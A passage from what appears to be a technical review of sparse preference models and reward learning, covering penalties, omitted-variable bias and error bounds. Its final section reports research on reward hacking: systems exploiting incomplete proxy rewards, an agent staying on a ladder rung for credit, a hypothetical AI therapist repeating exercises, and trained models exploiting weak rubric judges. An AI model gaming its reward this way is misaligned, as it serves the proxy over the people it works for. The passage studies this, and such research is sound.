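| Mixed dataset (preference-700K) | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
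| New preferences, after 50 examples | – | 53.5% | 72.1% |

The sparse mixture predicts average preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one but adapts much better. For the last row, Wang and colleagues froze the experts and adjusted only the router to a new criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. The sparse mixture gained 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary one.

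Sparse routing alone didn't produce specialised experts. In one run without the penalty on similar scores, experts were only 0.06 percentage points better than average on the topics the router sent them, compared with 5.8 points with the penalty. The benefit for new preferences depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained the experts on LMArena votes instead, the adapted sparse mixture reached 79.2% and the ordinary one 78.7%.

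These results fit the idea that people weigh attributes differently in different contexts, but they don't show how many attributes people use in each context. We also can't infer the number of contexts from the number of experts, because some of the 20 experts were almost duplicates, with activation correlations of up to 0.96.

Wang and colleagues also ran the 32-feature method of Movva and colleagues on preference-700K, a dataset that includes mathematics and programming questions, which Movva and colleagues had excluded. The method reached only 60.4%. The drop suggests that a short list of features that works for matters of taste may miss much of what people want from other kinds of answers.

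### Ten dimensions with names

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, came closest to testing a short list of dimensions on individual people. They asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas and "emotional depth" for films. They then found a direction for each dimension in an embedding with 4,096 coordinates. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about dilemmas and 449 each made 20 about films.

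For participants who saw only the choices, models using the ten named directions predicted held-out choices better than models using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them capture on average only 0.24% (10/4,096) of the variation between options, while the named ones capture about 15%. Ten principal components are a stronger baseline. The named directions beat them on dilemmas and roughly matched them on films, so people can get a readable description without losing accuracy.

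Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted the weights with an L2 penalty, so their models are dense within the ten dimensions. They still report that most participants' weights were concentrated on a few dimensions. Dense preferences can also produce this pattern. If ten weights are drawn independently from a bell curve, the three largest account for about 74% of the sum of squared weights on average.

Some participants could also confirm or delete the model's inferences about them. This improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for dilemmas but not for films, where accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Participants in the film study still preferred the summaries based on their corrections. People may therefore like a short description of their preferences even if it doesn't help predict their choices.

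For chatbot answers, the method found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and depth. Together they captured only 6% of the variation between answers, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test these dimensions on people, so the gains for dilemmas and films may not extend to chatbot answers.

### Is the sparsity in the data or in the method?

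An L1 penalty produces zeros and a sparse autoencoder produces a few active features, whether or not the underlying preferences are sparse. *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) addresses the same problem in economics with a model that separately estimates how many predictors matter and how strongly to shrink their effects. An L1 penalty controls both with a single number, so it may drop a predictor just because noisy data call for shrinkage.

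In *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri applied their model to six datasets from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Most of the datasets supported a wide range of models, often with many predictors, rather than a single sparse one. Clear sparse patterns tended to appear only if the analyst assumed from the start that few predictors matter. Fava and Lopes later objected, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, that this result is sensitive to the assumed distribution of the nonzero effects.

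Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard found in *The Fragility of Sparsity* that sparse estimates can change with apparently harmless choices about how to code the data, such as which category to use as the reference. Suppose chatbot answers come as prose, lists or tables, and a reader likes prose one unit more than either of the others. If lists are the reference, the weights are 1 for prose and 0 for tables; if prose is the reference, lists and tables each get a weight of −1. Both versions describe the same reader, but the second has twice as many nonzero weights and twice the L1 penalty. In their economic applications, such changes could move an estimate by two standard errors or more.

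They also propose tests of the sparsity assumption that compare a sparse estimate with an unpenalised one. If the assumption holds, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three of their applications. Such a test could also work for a frozen reward model, because rm-static has about 37 comparisons for each of the 2,048 coordinates. Logistic regression would need its own version, since maximum likelihood overestimates the length of w when there are many attributes.

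With autoencoder features, even the attributes may not be reproducible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Runs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only around 30% of them. Describing the same person's preferences might therefore take three nonzero weights with one run's features and ten with another's.

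The much smaller lists of Movva and colleagues may be more stable. They trained two autoencoders with different starting values on Anthropic's comparisons, then matched each feature in one to the feature in the other with the most similar description. The matches they show are close, such as two versions of "asks clarifying questions instead of answering". But this method matches every feature, however poorly, so we can't infer from a few good examples what share of the features recurs.

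### A test that could tell the difference

A better test would fit three models to the same people and attributes: one with an L1 penalty, one with an L2 penalty and one in which people share a few dimensions. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each model and choose among them using people who aren't in the final test. For each new person, the models would learn from some of that person's answers and predict the rest.

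The researchers would repeat this with more and more answers per person, and then again after randomly rotating the attributes. Rotation leaves the predictions of the L2 model and the shared-dimension model unchanged, but it destroys sparsity. The three views predict different results:

| If each person's weights are | Best model with few answers | L1 support as answers increase | L1 accuracy after rotation |
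|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, with different attributes for each person | L1 | Levels off | Falls sharply |
| Built from a few shared, dense dimensions | Shared dimensions | Keeps growing | Changes little |
| Dense and different for each person | L2, by a small margin | Keeps growing | Changes little |

In the running example, hard thresholding performs much better than the plain average, but a random rotation would remove that advantage. If an L1 penalty on a real reward model helped just as much after rotation as before, the benefit would have to come from shrinkage.

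Testing on new topics would also expose models that weight the wrong one of two correlated attributes, because the two may not be correlated on those topics.

The researchers should also repeat the L1 analysis on simulated answers to the same pairs. They could generate these answers with the fitted L2 model, which has no zero weights. If the support again grew from about 4.5% to 7.5%, we would know that dense preferences can produce this growth.

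PRISM and Community Alignment contain too few comparisons per annotator for the individual part of this test. The gains to be detected are also small. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a difference of one percentage point in accuracy at two standard errors takes about 4,000 held-out comparisons, and more if many come from the same people.

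## What a sparse estimate gets wrong when preferences are not sparse

We can't tell from the available data whether people's preferences are sparse, so anyone who fits a sparse model may be fitting the wrong one. The harm depends on what the model leaves out. Leaving out many tiny weights barely affects its predictions, but learning the weights precisely can take a hundred times as many comparisons. If the model leaves out an important attribute that correlates with attributes it includes, the other weights can have the wrong sign, and more data won't correct them.

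### Many small weights

Theorists usually call a preference vector of length 1 approximately k-sparse if its absolute weights add up to at most √k. Every exactly k-sparse vector of length 1 meets this limit, but so do many vectors with no zero weights. For k = 10 the limit is 3.16, so a person who puts a weight of 0.998 on accuracy and 0.002 on each of 999 other attributes has approximately 10-sparse preferences.

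Preferences that are only approximately sparse can be much harder to learn. For exactly sparse preferences and noise-free answers, normalised binary iterative hard thresholding achieves an error of about k/n after n comparisons. For approximately sparse preferences, *Optimal Quantized Compressed Sensing via Projected Gradient Descent* (Chen and Yuan, 2024) analysed an efficient algorithm that achieves an error of about (k/n)^(1/3). The best known lower bound was still k/n, so a much faster method seemed possible. In July 2026, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan) proved that no method can guarantee an error below about (k/n)^(1/3). These rates leave out constants and logarithms.

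The proof constructs two people with different preferences who give identical answers. Ann cares only about accuracy. Ben gives accuracy the same weight but also gives small weights to s other attributes. The squares of these small weights add up to r², which is about 1% of Ben's total squared weight when r = 0.1.

Ben can disagree with Ann only if his small weights outweigh the difference in accuracy. Their combined effect on a random comparison is typically about r, so this can happen only on close calls, which make up roughly a share r of all comparisons. We can choose Ben's small weights so that they cancel out on every close call, which requires solving about nr equations with s unknowns and is possible if s is larger than nr. On all other comparisons, the difference in accuracy is too large for the small weights to matter. Ann and Ben then give the same answers to all n comparisons,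 although their preference vectors are about r apart. Any method returns the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong by at least about r/2 for one of them.

Approximate sparsity limits how many small weights Ben can have. If he has s equal small weights, their absolute values add up to r√s. This sum must stay below about √k, so s can be at most about k/r². Setting this limit equal to nr gives r = (k/n)^(1/3).

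Under stricter definitions of approximate sparsity, the error falls faster as n grows. For a number q between 0 and 1, we can require the sum of |wⱼ|^q to be at most k^(1 − q/2). The definition above is the case q = 1, and exact sparsity is the limit as q approaches 0. Ben can then have about k/r^(2q/(2−q)) small weights, and the same argument gives a best possible error of (k/n)^((2−q)/(2+q)). The table applies this to k = 10 and an error of 0.1, again without constants and logarithms.

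| Type of sparsity | Ben's small weights | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (q = 0) | 10 | 100 |
| Intermediate (q = 1/2) | about 46 | about 460 |
| Approximate (q = 1) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The count of 100 leaves out the comparisons needed to find the support. *Improved Bounds for Universal One-Bit Compressive Sensing* (2017) proves that these add a term of order k log(d/k), which is 46 in the running example.

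The count of 10,000 applies only if there are about 1,000 attributes or more, because otherwise Ben can't have so many small weights. With d attributes, an analyst who ignores sparsity needs about d/e comparisons for an error of e, which is also 10,000 when d = 1,000 and e = 0.1. So in the worst case, approximate sparsity doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed for an error of 0.1. If an error of 0.2 is acceptable, it reduces the number from 5,000 to 1,250. For errors below 0.1, the method that ignores sparsity has the better guarantee.

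Adding known random thresholds (dither) doesn't solve the problem, because Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan prove the same exponent for dithered answers. But their result concerns the worst case. Ben's small weights depend on the list of comparisons, and the theorem shows that someone like Ben exists for almost every random list. Preferences that don't depend on the list may be much easier to learn. Ann and Ben would also agree on about 97% of new random comparisons, so confusing them does little harm to predictions.

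### Leaving out an attribute that matters

A model can lack an attribute because nobody thought of it or because an L1 penalty set its weight to zero. Let S be the attributes in the model and T the ones it leaves out. The person's total for a comparison is ⟨x_S, w_S⟩ + ⟨x_T, w_T⟩. Σ_SS contains the covariances among the included attributes, and Σ_ST contains those between included and omitted ones. If every attribute has variance 1, the covariances are correlations.

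When the differences are Gaussian, a linear formula predicts the omitted attributes from the included ones, and the remainder z is independent of x_S:

x_T = Σ_TS Σ_SS⁻¹ x_S + z

Here Σ_TS is Σ_ST with rows and columns swapped. Substituting this into the total gives

total = ⟨x_S, v⟩ + ⟨z, w_T⟩, with v = w_S + Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_ST w_T

The second term is unrelated to the included attributes, so it looks like random error. An analyst who knows only x_S cannot distinguish this person from someone with weights v who chooses inconsistently.

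Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, show that for Gaussian data with any correlations, the expected squared error of a model fitted to such answers is smallest at a multiple of the underlying weights, which here are v. This holds for any rule that turns totals into answers, even a random one. A Bradley-Terry fit has the same direction, because any component in another direction would only add variation unrelated to the answers. More data therefore bring the estimate closer to v, which can be far from w_S.

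Suppose a person cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the model includes only length. Accuracy and length each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Then w_S is 0 and v = 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so length gets a positive weight although the person doesn't care about it. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is 0.705 for ρ = 0.6, so the model correctly predicts about 70% of the person's choices.

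The fitted weight can even have the wrong sign. If the person also dislikes length, with a weight of −0.2, the fitted weight is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. The model then predicts that this person will choose longer answers, and about 65% of its predictions are still correct.

In linear regression this is called omitted-variable bias. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows that with one included and one omitted variable, the bias is the omitted variable's weight times the slope from regressing it on the included one. In the example, that is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

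An omitted attribute does less harm if it is uncorrelated with the included ones. Then Σ_ST is zero and v equals w_S, but the additional noise shrinks all the fitted Bradley-Terry weights by about the same factor. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, simulated samples of 3,000 choices in which two attributes and random error contributed equally. Leaving out one attribute lowered the average weight on the other from 1.00 to 0.66. The person looks less consistent than they are, but the ratios between the remaining weights stay about the same. Varying attributes independently therefore prevents the wrong signs but not the shrinkage.

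Reward models seem to make the same kind of mistake as the length model. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Bradley-Terry models struggle to learn whether a mathematics solution is correct because this requires checking the steps; they rely instead on how detailed the solution is. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, although the training data contained no explicit preference for length. Longer answers may also be better, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of it is due to a mistake.

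Adding a rough measure of the missing attribute only partly solves the problem. Suppose the model also includes an accuracy score that correlates at 0.8 with true accuracy and has errors unrelated to length. The formula then gives weights of 0.67 on the score and 0.28 on length. The model predicts about 82% of choices but still rewards length itself. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) simulated choices that depended on exact features, then fitted a model that used perturbed ones. Part of the resulting error remained even with enough comparisons to make the statistical error small.

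The formula for v also assumes the differences are Gaussian. *The Mismatch Principle* (2018) points out that for other distributions, least squares may not find the right direction even with unlimited data.

How closely people look at a pair can be an omitted variable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which answer A is better than B and B is better than C, but people pay close attention only when comparing B with C. They might choose A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time each, and B over C 62% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, with scores of about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C.

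### A good score with most of the weights missing

An analyst would normally check an estimate on new comparisons. Suppose the estimate gets ten weights exactly right, these ten account for 80% of the sum of squared weights, and the other 990 are set to zero. If the differences are independent Gaussians, the correlation between the estimated and true totals is √0.8, or 0.89. The formula from the length example then gives a comparison accuracy of about 85%.

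If the ten weights are equal, each is 0.28, and if the other 990 are equal, each is 0.014. The 990 then make up 83% of the sum of absolute weights. The estimate leaves them out and still predicts 85% of choices, because their many small effects mostly cancel out in a random comparison.

The effects of the ignored attributes don't cancel out in every comparison. If one option is better by one standard deviation on a single kept attribute, and the other is better by the same amount on each of 30 ignored attributes, the person prefers the second option (0.43 against 0.28), but the model picks the first. Random test pairs rarely look like this, but answers optimised to score highly on the estimate might.

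Human inconsistency makes the gap even harder to see. For a person with β = 2, the true weights would correctly predict 78% of choices, and the ten-attribute estimate 74%.

When attributes are correlated, how well a model predicts choices depends on where the test data come from. The length model correctly predicts 70% of choices on new pairs from the same source, where length and accuracy still have a correlation of 0.6. It would predict 50% in data where the correlation was zero, and 30% where it was −0.6, for instance because weak answers contain a lot of padding. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly warns that a reward model's high accuracy on data like its training data doesn't guarantee robustness.

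### Penalties that keep the small weights

The simplest way to avoid forcing small weights to zero is to use an L2 penalty. However, it also shrinks the large weights, and if preferences really are sparse, it loses most of the reduction in comparisons that a sparse estimate allows.

*A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao, 2015) proposes a compromise called lava, which splits each weight into a sum of two parts and applies an L1 penalty to one and an L2 penalty to the other. The older elastic net also combines the two penalties but applies both to the whole weight. The table shows what each method does to a large and a small raw estimate when both penalty strengths are 1/2.

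| Penalty | Raw estimate 2 | Raw estimate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| Elastic net | 1.17 | 0 |
| Lava | 1.75 | 0.13 |

Lava shrinks large estimates as L1 does and small ones as L2 does. With the best penalty strengths, its expected prediction error is never higher than L1's or L2's. In simulations with strengths chosen from the data, it did about as well as L1 when the weights were very sparse and about as well as L2 when they were dense. These results are for numerical measurements, not yes-or-no answers. Lava also requires tuning two penalties, and its estimates are never sparse, so it doesn't give a short list of what a person cares about.

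With enough data, an analyst may not need a penalty at all. Kolesár and colleagues, who tested the sparsity assumption in economics, calculate that in linear regression with evenly distributed noise, assuming sparsity can at best multiply the standard error of a single weight by √(1 − d/n), where d is the number of attributes and n is the number of observations. With five observations per attribute, this is a reduction of at most 11%. If the same formula held for logistic regression, the reduction would be at most about 1% for a frozen reward model with 2,048 weights and the 76,300 comparisons in rm-static. But when a single person gives 500 answers about 1,000 attributes, the analyst has to assume something about the weights.

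### Refitting

An L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. Analysts often correct this by refitting the selected attributes without a penalty, which would turn 1.75 back into 2 in the table. But refitting leaves the small weight at zero, and if the omitted attribute correlates with the remaining ones, the refitted weights converge to v. In the length model, refitting gives a positive weight however much data there is.

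A more careful version selects attributes twice. To estimate the weight on length, the analyst selects attributes that predict the person's choices, then attributes that predict length, and refits the model with all of them. The second step should often find accuracy, because it correlates with length. However, *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) reports substantial bias when both steps miss the same attribute. In its linear regression simulations, this happened even with 10,000 observations and 4,000 candidate variables, only five of which mattered.

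Whether the L1 penalty drops a variable depends on the variable's weight times its standard deviation. The penalty may therefore drop an attribute such as humour because few pairs differ in it, even if the person cares about it a lot. A weaker penalty doesn't reliably help and can lead to substantial bias. Wüthrich and Zhu recommend adding variables that theory or prior knowledge suggests, whether or not the penalty selects them. When there are fewer variables than observations, they also recommend regression without a penalty, which was unbiased in their simulations but gave somewhat wider confidence intervals.

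### Checks on shifted data

New comparisons can reveal a wrong weight if the correlation that produced it doesn't hold in them. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for this with pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer would get every such pair wrong.

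The test selects pairs by what people chose, so it also picks up careless choices by people who do like long answers. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model is biased. A model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The analyst should therefore also test the model on pairs selected only by their attributes, such as accurate and inaccurate answers of equal length.

Asking people the same question twice can show that a model is missing an attribute, without the analyst guessing which one. The person who cares only about accuracy gives the same answer both times. But a model that includes only length treats the choices it can't explain as random errors, so it predicts matching answers only about 62% of the time. If people repeat their answers much more often than the model predicts, some of what looked like error must come from attributes the model doesn't include.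 This check takes extra questions, and people may repeat an answer because they remember it.

Removing a detected bias can cause new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of two corrections for length, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A correction also may not carry over to new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a different test set.

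### Reporting every vector that fits

An analyst can report all the preference vectors consistent with the answers instead of choosing one. For example, people with weights of (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.3) on two present-or-absent attributes give the same noise-free answers. With the first weight scaled to 1, these answers are consistent with any second weight between 0 and 1. The linear-programming method for sparse recovery picks the consistent vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which sets the second weight to 0. This estimate suggests that the person doesn't care about the second attribute, even though it could matter almost as much as the first.

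If the answers are noise-free, each comparison is a linear inequality on the person's attribute weights. A computer can then quickly find the lowest and highest score difference for a new pair across all weight vectors of limited size that fit the answers. If both have the same sign, all these vectors predict the same choice; otherwise, the analyst can ask the person to compare the pair. However, the set of consistent vectors may be too large to be useful. With 500 answers and 1,000 attributes, it leaves most individual weights almost undetermined. Assuming sparsity makes the set smaller, but the results are then only as reliable as that assumption.

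The same problem arises if the analyst codes the attributes in several ways and combines the resulting ranges. In one of their applications, Kolesár and colleagues count about 3 trillion ways to choose which redundant variables to drop. Even combining the ranges from all of them would be valid only if the weights were sparse under at least one.

The set also doesn't include attributes that aren't on the list. In the length example, no weight on length reproduces all the answers, which would be a useful warning if people never made mistakes. But once the analyst allows for random errors, the plausible weights narrow toward a positive value as answers accumulate, and the set no longer includes the true weight of zero.

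## What happens when an AI system optimises an incomplete reward

The ten-attribute estimate in the previous section predicts 85% of a person's choices because the 990 attributes it omits mostly cancel out in a random pair. They may not cancel out once a system searches for high-scoring options. Suppose the system can raise each of the ten scored attributes by one standard deviation by lowering each of the other 990 by the same amount. The score rises by 2.8, but the person loses 14.1 on the omitted attributes. The true total falls by 11.2, about eleven times its typical size in a random comparison.

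### When attributes compete for resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such trades happen. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and a system changes the world to maximise a proxy, a reward that depends on only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so each improvement uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.

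Their first theorem is that if a system maximises the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

This isn't always bad for the person. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, assuming none can go below zero. The table shows one possible path.

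| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortly before the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, and even at a proxy score of 14 they are no worse off than at the start. They then lose 1.9 units over the last 1% of the score. If the website had started with 2 of each attribute, a total of 8, even the final state would have been a large improvement.

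The second theorem describes when losses can be arbitrarily large. It requires that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Then, for any level u, however bad, and any proxy that omits an attribute, full optimisation lowers utility to u or below if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, a system can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

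Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the website example meets this theorem's conditions, but the example can't produce unlimited losses. The limit on the squares keeps every attribute above −10, so the total never falls below −20.

Under some constraints, optimising an incomplete reward can leave a person much worse off, even if their preferences are a fixed vector of weights. Suppose a person gives two attributes a weight of 1 each, so their utility is the sum of the two. Both attributes start at 0, and the system's reward includes only the first. The system can change their levels as long as the sum of s + eˢ over the two levels s is at most 2. If the second attribute can fall to −100, the system raises the first to only 4.6, and the person's utility falls from 0 to −95.4. If the second can fall to −1,000, the first rises to only 6.9 and utility falls to −993. The losses are this large because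 each further gain in the first attribute requires a larger drop in the second.

Many attributes of chatbot answers have a lower limit. For example, an answer can't be less accurate than completely false. Some attributes also hardly compete with each other, since correcting an answer's spelling doesn't make it less accurate. The theorems matter most for systems that can change many things outside a single answer.

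### Rewarding the wrong attribute

A sparse estimate can also reward something the person doesn't value, because leaving out an attribute distorts the weights of others that correlate with it. In the earlier example, the reader cared about accuracy and disliked length, but the fitted weight on length was 0.4 instead of −0.2. If a chatbot pads its answers by three standard deviations without making them more accurate, its estimated score rises by 1.2 while its true score for that reader falls by 0.6.

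Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this kind of error in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to move the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. In the lifting task, an ordinary reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons, with a list of the cubes' properties as input, was 98% accurate before the swap and 54% after it. With 500 comparisons and camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model mostly preferred the wrong cube.

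The researchers then attached a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method turns the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation. It then splits the representation of each robot movement into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the model to base its prediction of the choice on the first part and to give the remainders of the two movements the same score. The table shows accuracy after the colour swap for models trained on two tasks together.

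| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, choices only | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Lifting, with reasons | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Placing, choices only | 67% | 76% | 82% | 77% |
| Placing, with reasons | 75% | 85% | 94% | 92% |

In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy without reasons improved unevenly and remained well below 100%, but 2,000 comparisons gave better results than 200 on both tasks. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that additional comparisons merely reinforce the reliance on spurious features.

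With 1,000 comparisons, giving reasons for a quarter of them was enough to reach 78% on lifting. More varied data also helped. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, and training one model on camera images from all four raised accuracy on pulling from 5% to 59% without any reasons.

In a separate set of robot tasks, a reward model's accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of robots trained with it. This supports testing reward models on shifted data before optimising them. But software generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, whereas real people may give wrong reasons or fail to think of relevant ones.

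### Means treated as ends

Even a reward model with a complete list of attributes can reward the wrong thing. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but if its reward model rewards vegetables themselves rather than health, it will keep serving vegetables.

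*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a system with three states to show how harmful this confusion can be. The waiting state is worth 0. Each attempt to leave it has probability ε of reaching a preparatory state, which is worth −1 per step. From there, the system can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth M. After the goal, it returns to waiting.

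With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best strategy is to keep moving, which earns only about 0.97 units per step because the system spends most of its time waiting. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the preparatory state 5 instead of −1. Staying there forever earns 5 units of learned reward per step, compared with about 1.03 for repeatedly reaching the goal. The system therefore stays, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible average. The same happens whenever the learned reward for the preparatory state is above about 0.99, which is an error of about 2% of the goal's reward.

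The error arises because people often judge a step by where it leads, while standard reward learning assumes they judge only its immediate benefit. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the expected future benefit of each state plus a constant. This holds even with unlimited data and a separate score for every state.

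Severe harm also requires an environment where the system can't visit the most rewarding states often but can stay in states that are useful for reaching them and unrewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove severe harm only for their three-state example, but they point to a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung because the learned reward gave it credit for being there.

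Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward comes from patients resisting a compulsion for a minute, it could repeat that exercise indefinitely, because cured patients leave and the reward stops. This problem mainly affects systems that act over time, since a chatbot that writes a single answer can't return to an earlier state to collect the same reward again.

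### Recent measurements of over-optimisation

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a system's true reward changes as it optimises a learned one. The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this problem persists in chatbots trained with a reward model, in chatbots trained directly on comparisons, and when software picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

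Recent experiments have tested rubrics, weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria that resemble a sparse reward with known attributes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a weaker AI judge to check the criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the same answers to separate test questions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge rose to 72%. On science, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

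Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always counted towards the reward.

| Stronger judge's score | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half ignored at each step | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half ignored at each step | 69.8% | 57.4% |

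A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers scored only 27.0% on medicine. This suggests that concentrating a reward on a few informative criteria can make the reward easier to exploit, although each condition was run only once.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's grading mistakes from the problem of criteria missing from the list. It compares the training judge's decisions with those of three leading AI models. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges graded the same criteria, so the difference reflects the weak judge's mistakes rather than missing criteria.

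Even with the strong judge, the incomplete list remained a problem. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete but less correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics mainly rewarded an answer for including particular content, so this looks like the trade-off that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, in which improving the listed attributes makes the unlisted ones worse. However, the evidence is correlational, and none of the judges were people.

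Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks all answers correctly, so no amount of selection makes the result worse. Errors matter when they make bad answers look better than good ones.

### Changing the reward along the way

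Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the world changes. At each point, the person names the attributes that give the most utility per unit of the resource. At the start of the website example, a small increase in revenue or engagement uses a seventh as much of the resource as the same increase in diversity or well-being, so the designers name revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, they all give the same utility per unit of the resource, and the designers stop the system at the best possible total of 20.

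The reward can then be sparse at any moment even if the person's values aren't. But the person has to know which attributes currently matter most, and the system must change the world slowly enough for the person to react. The guarantee also assumes that the system never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

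Another option is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that isn't in the proxy. Suppose the website starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The squares add up to only 80, so the system can raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each without changing diversity or well-being. The total rises to 19.5, whereas unrestricted optimisation would lower it to 14.1. This option is difficult because the system must avoid changing attributes that nobody has listed.

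### Caution about unmeasured directions

An analyst can also make the reward more cautious. Zhu and colleagues score each option by the lowest value it has under any plausible set of weights:

cautious score = ⟨x, ŵ⟩ − c √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x)

Here x is the option's attributes minus those of a reference option. Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the comparisons in the data, so it measures how much the compared options differed in each direction. The number c sets the degree of caution, and the small constant λ keeps the formula defined. If the attributes are uncorrelated and λ is negligible, an attribute whose differences had a hundredth of the usual variance gets ten times the usual deduction.

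Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a system that chooses by the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. With the cautious score, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In general, this guarantee holds only if the data cover the attributes of the best option well.

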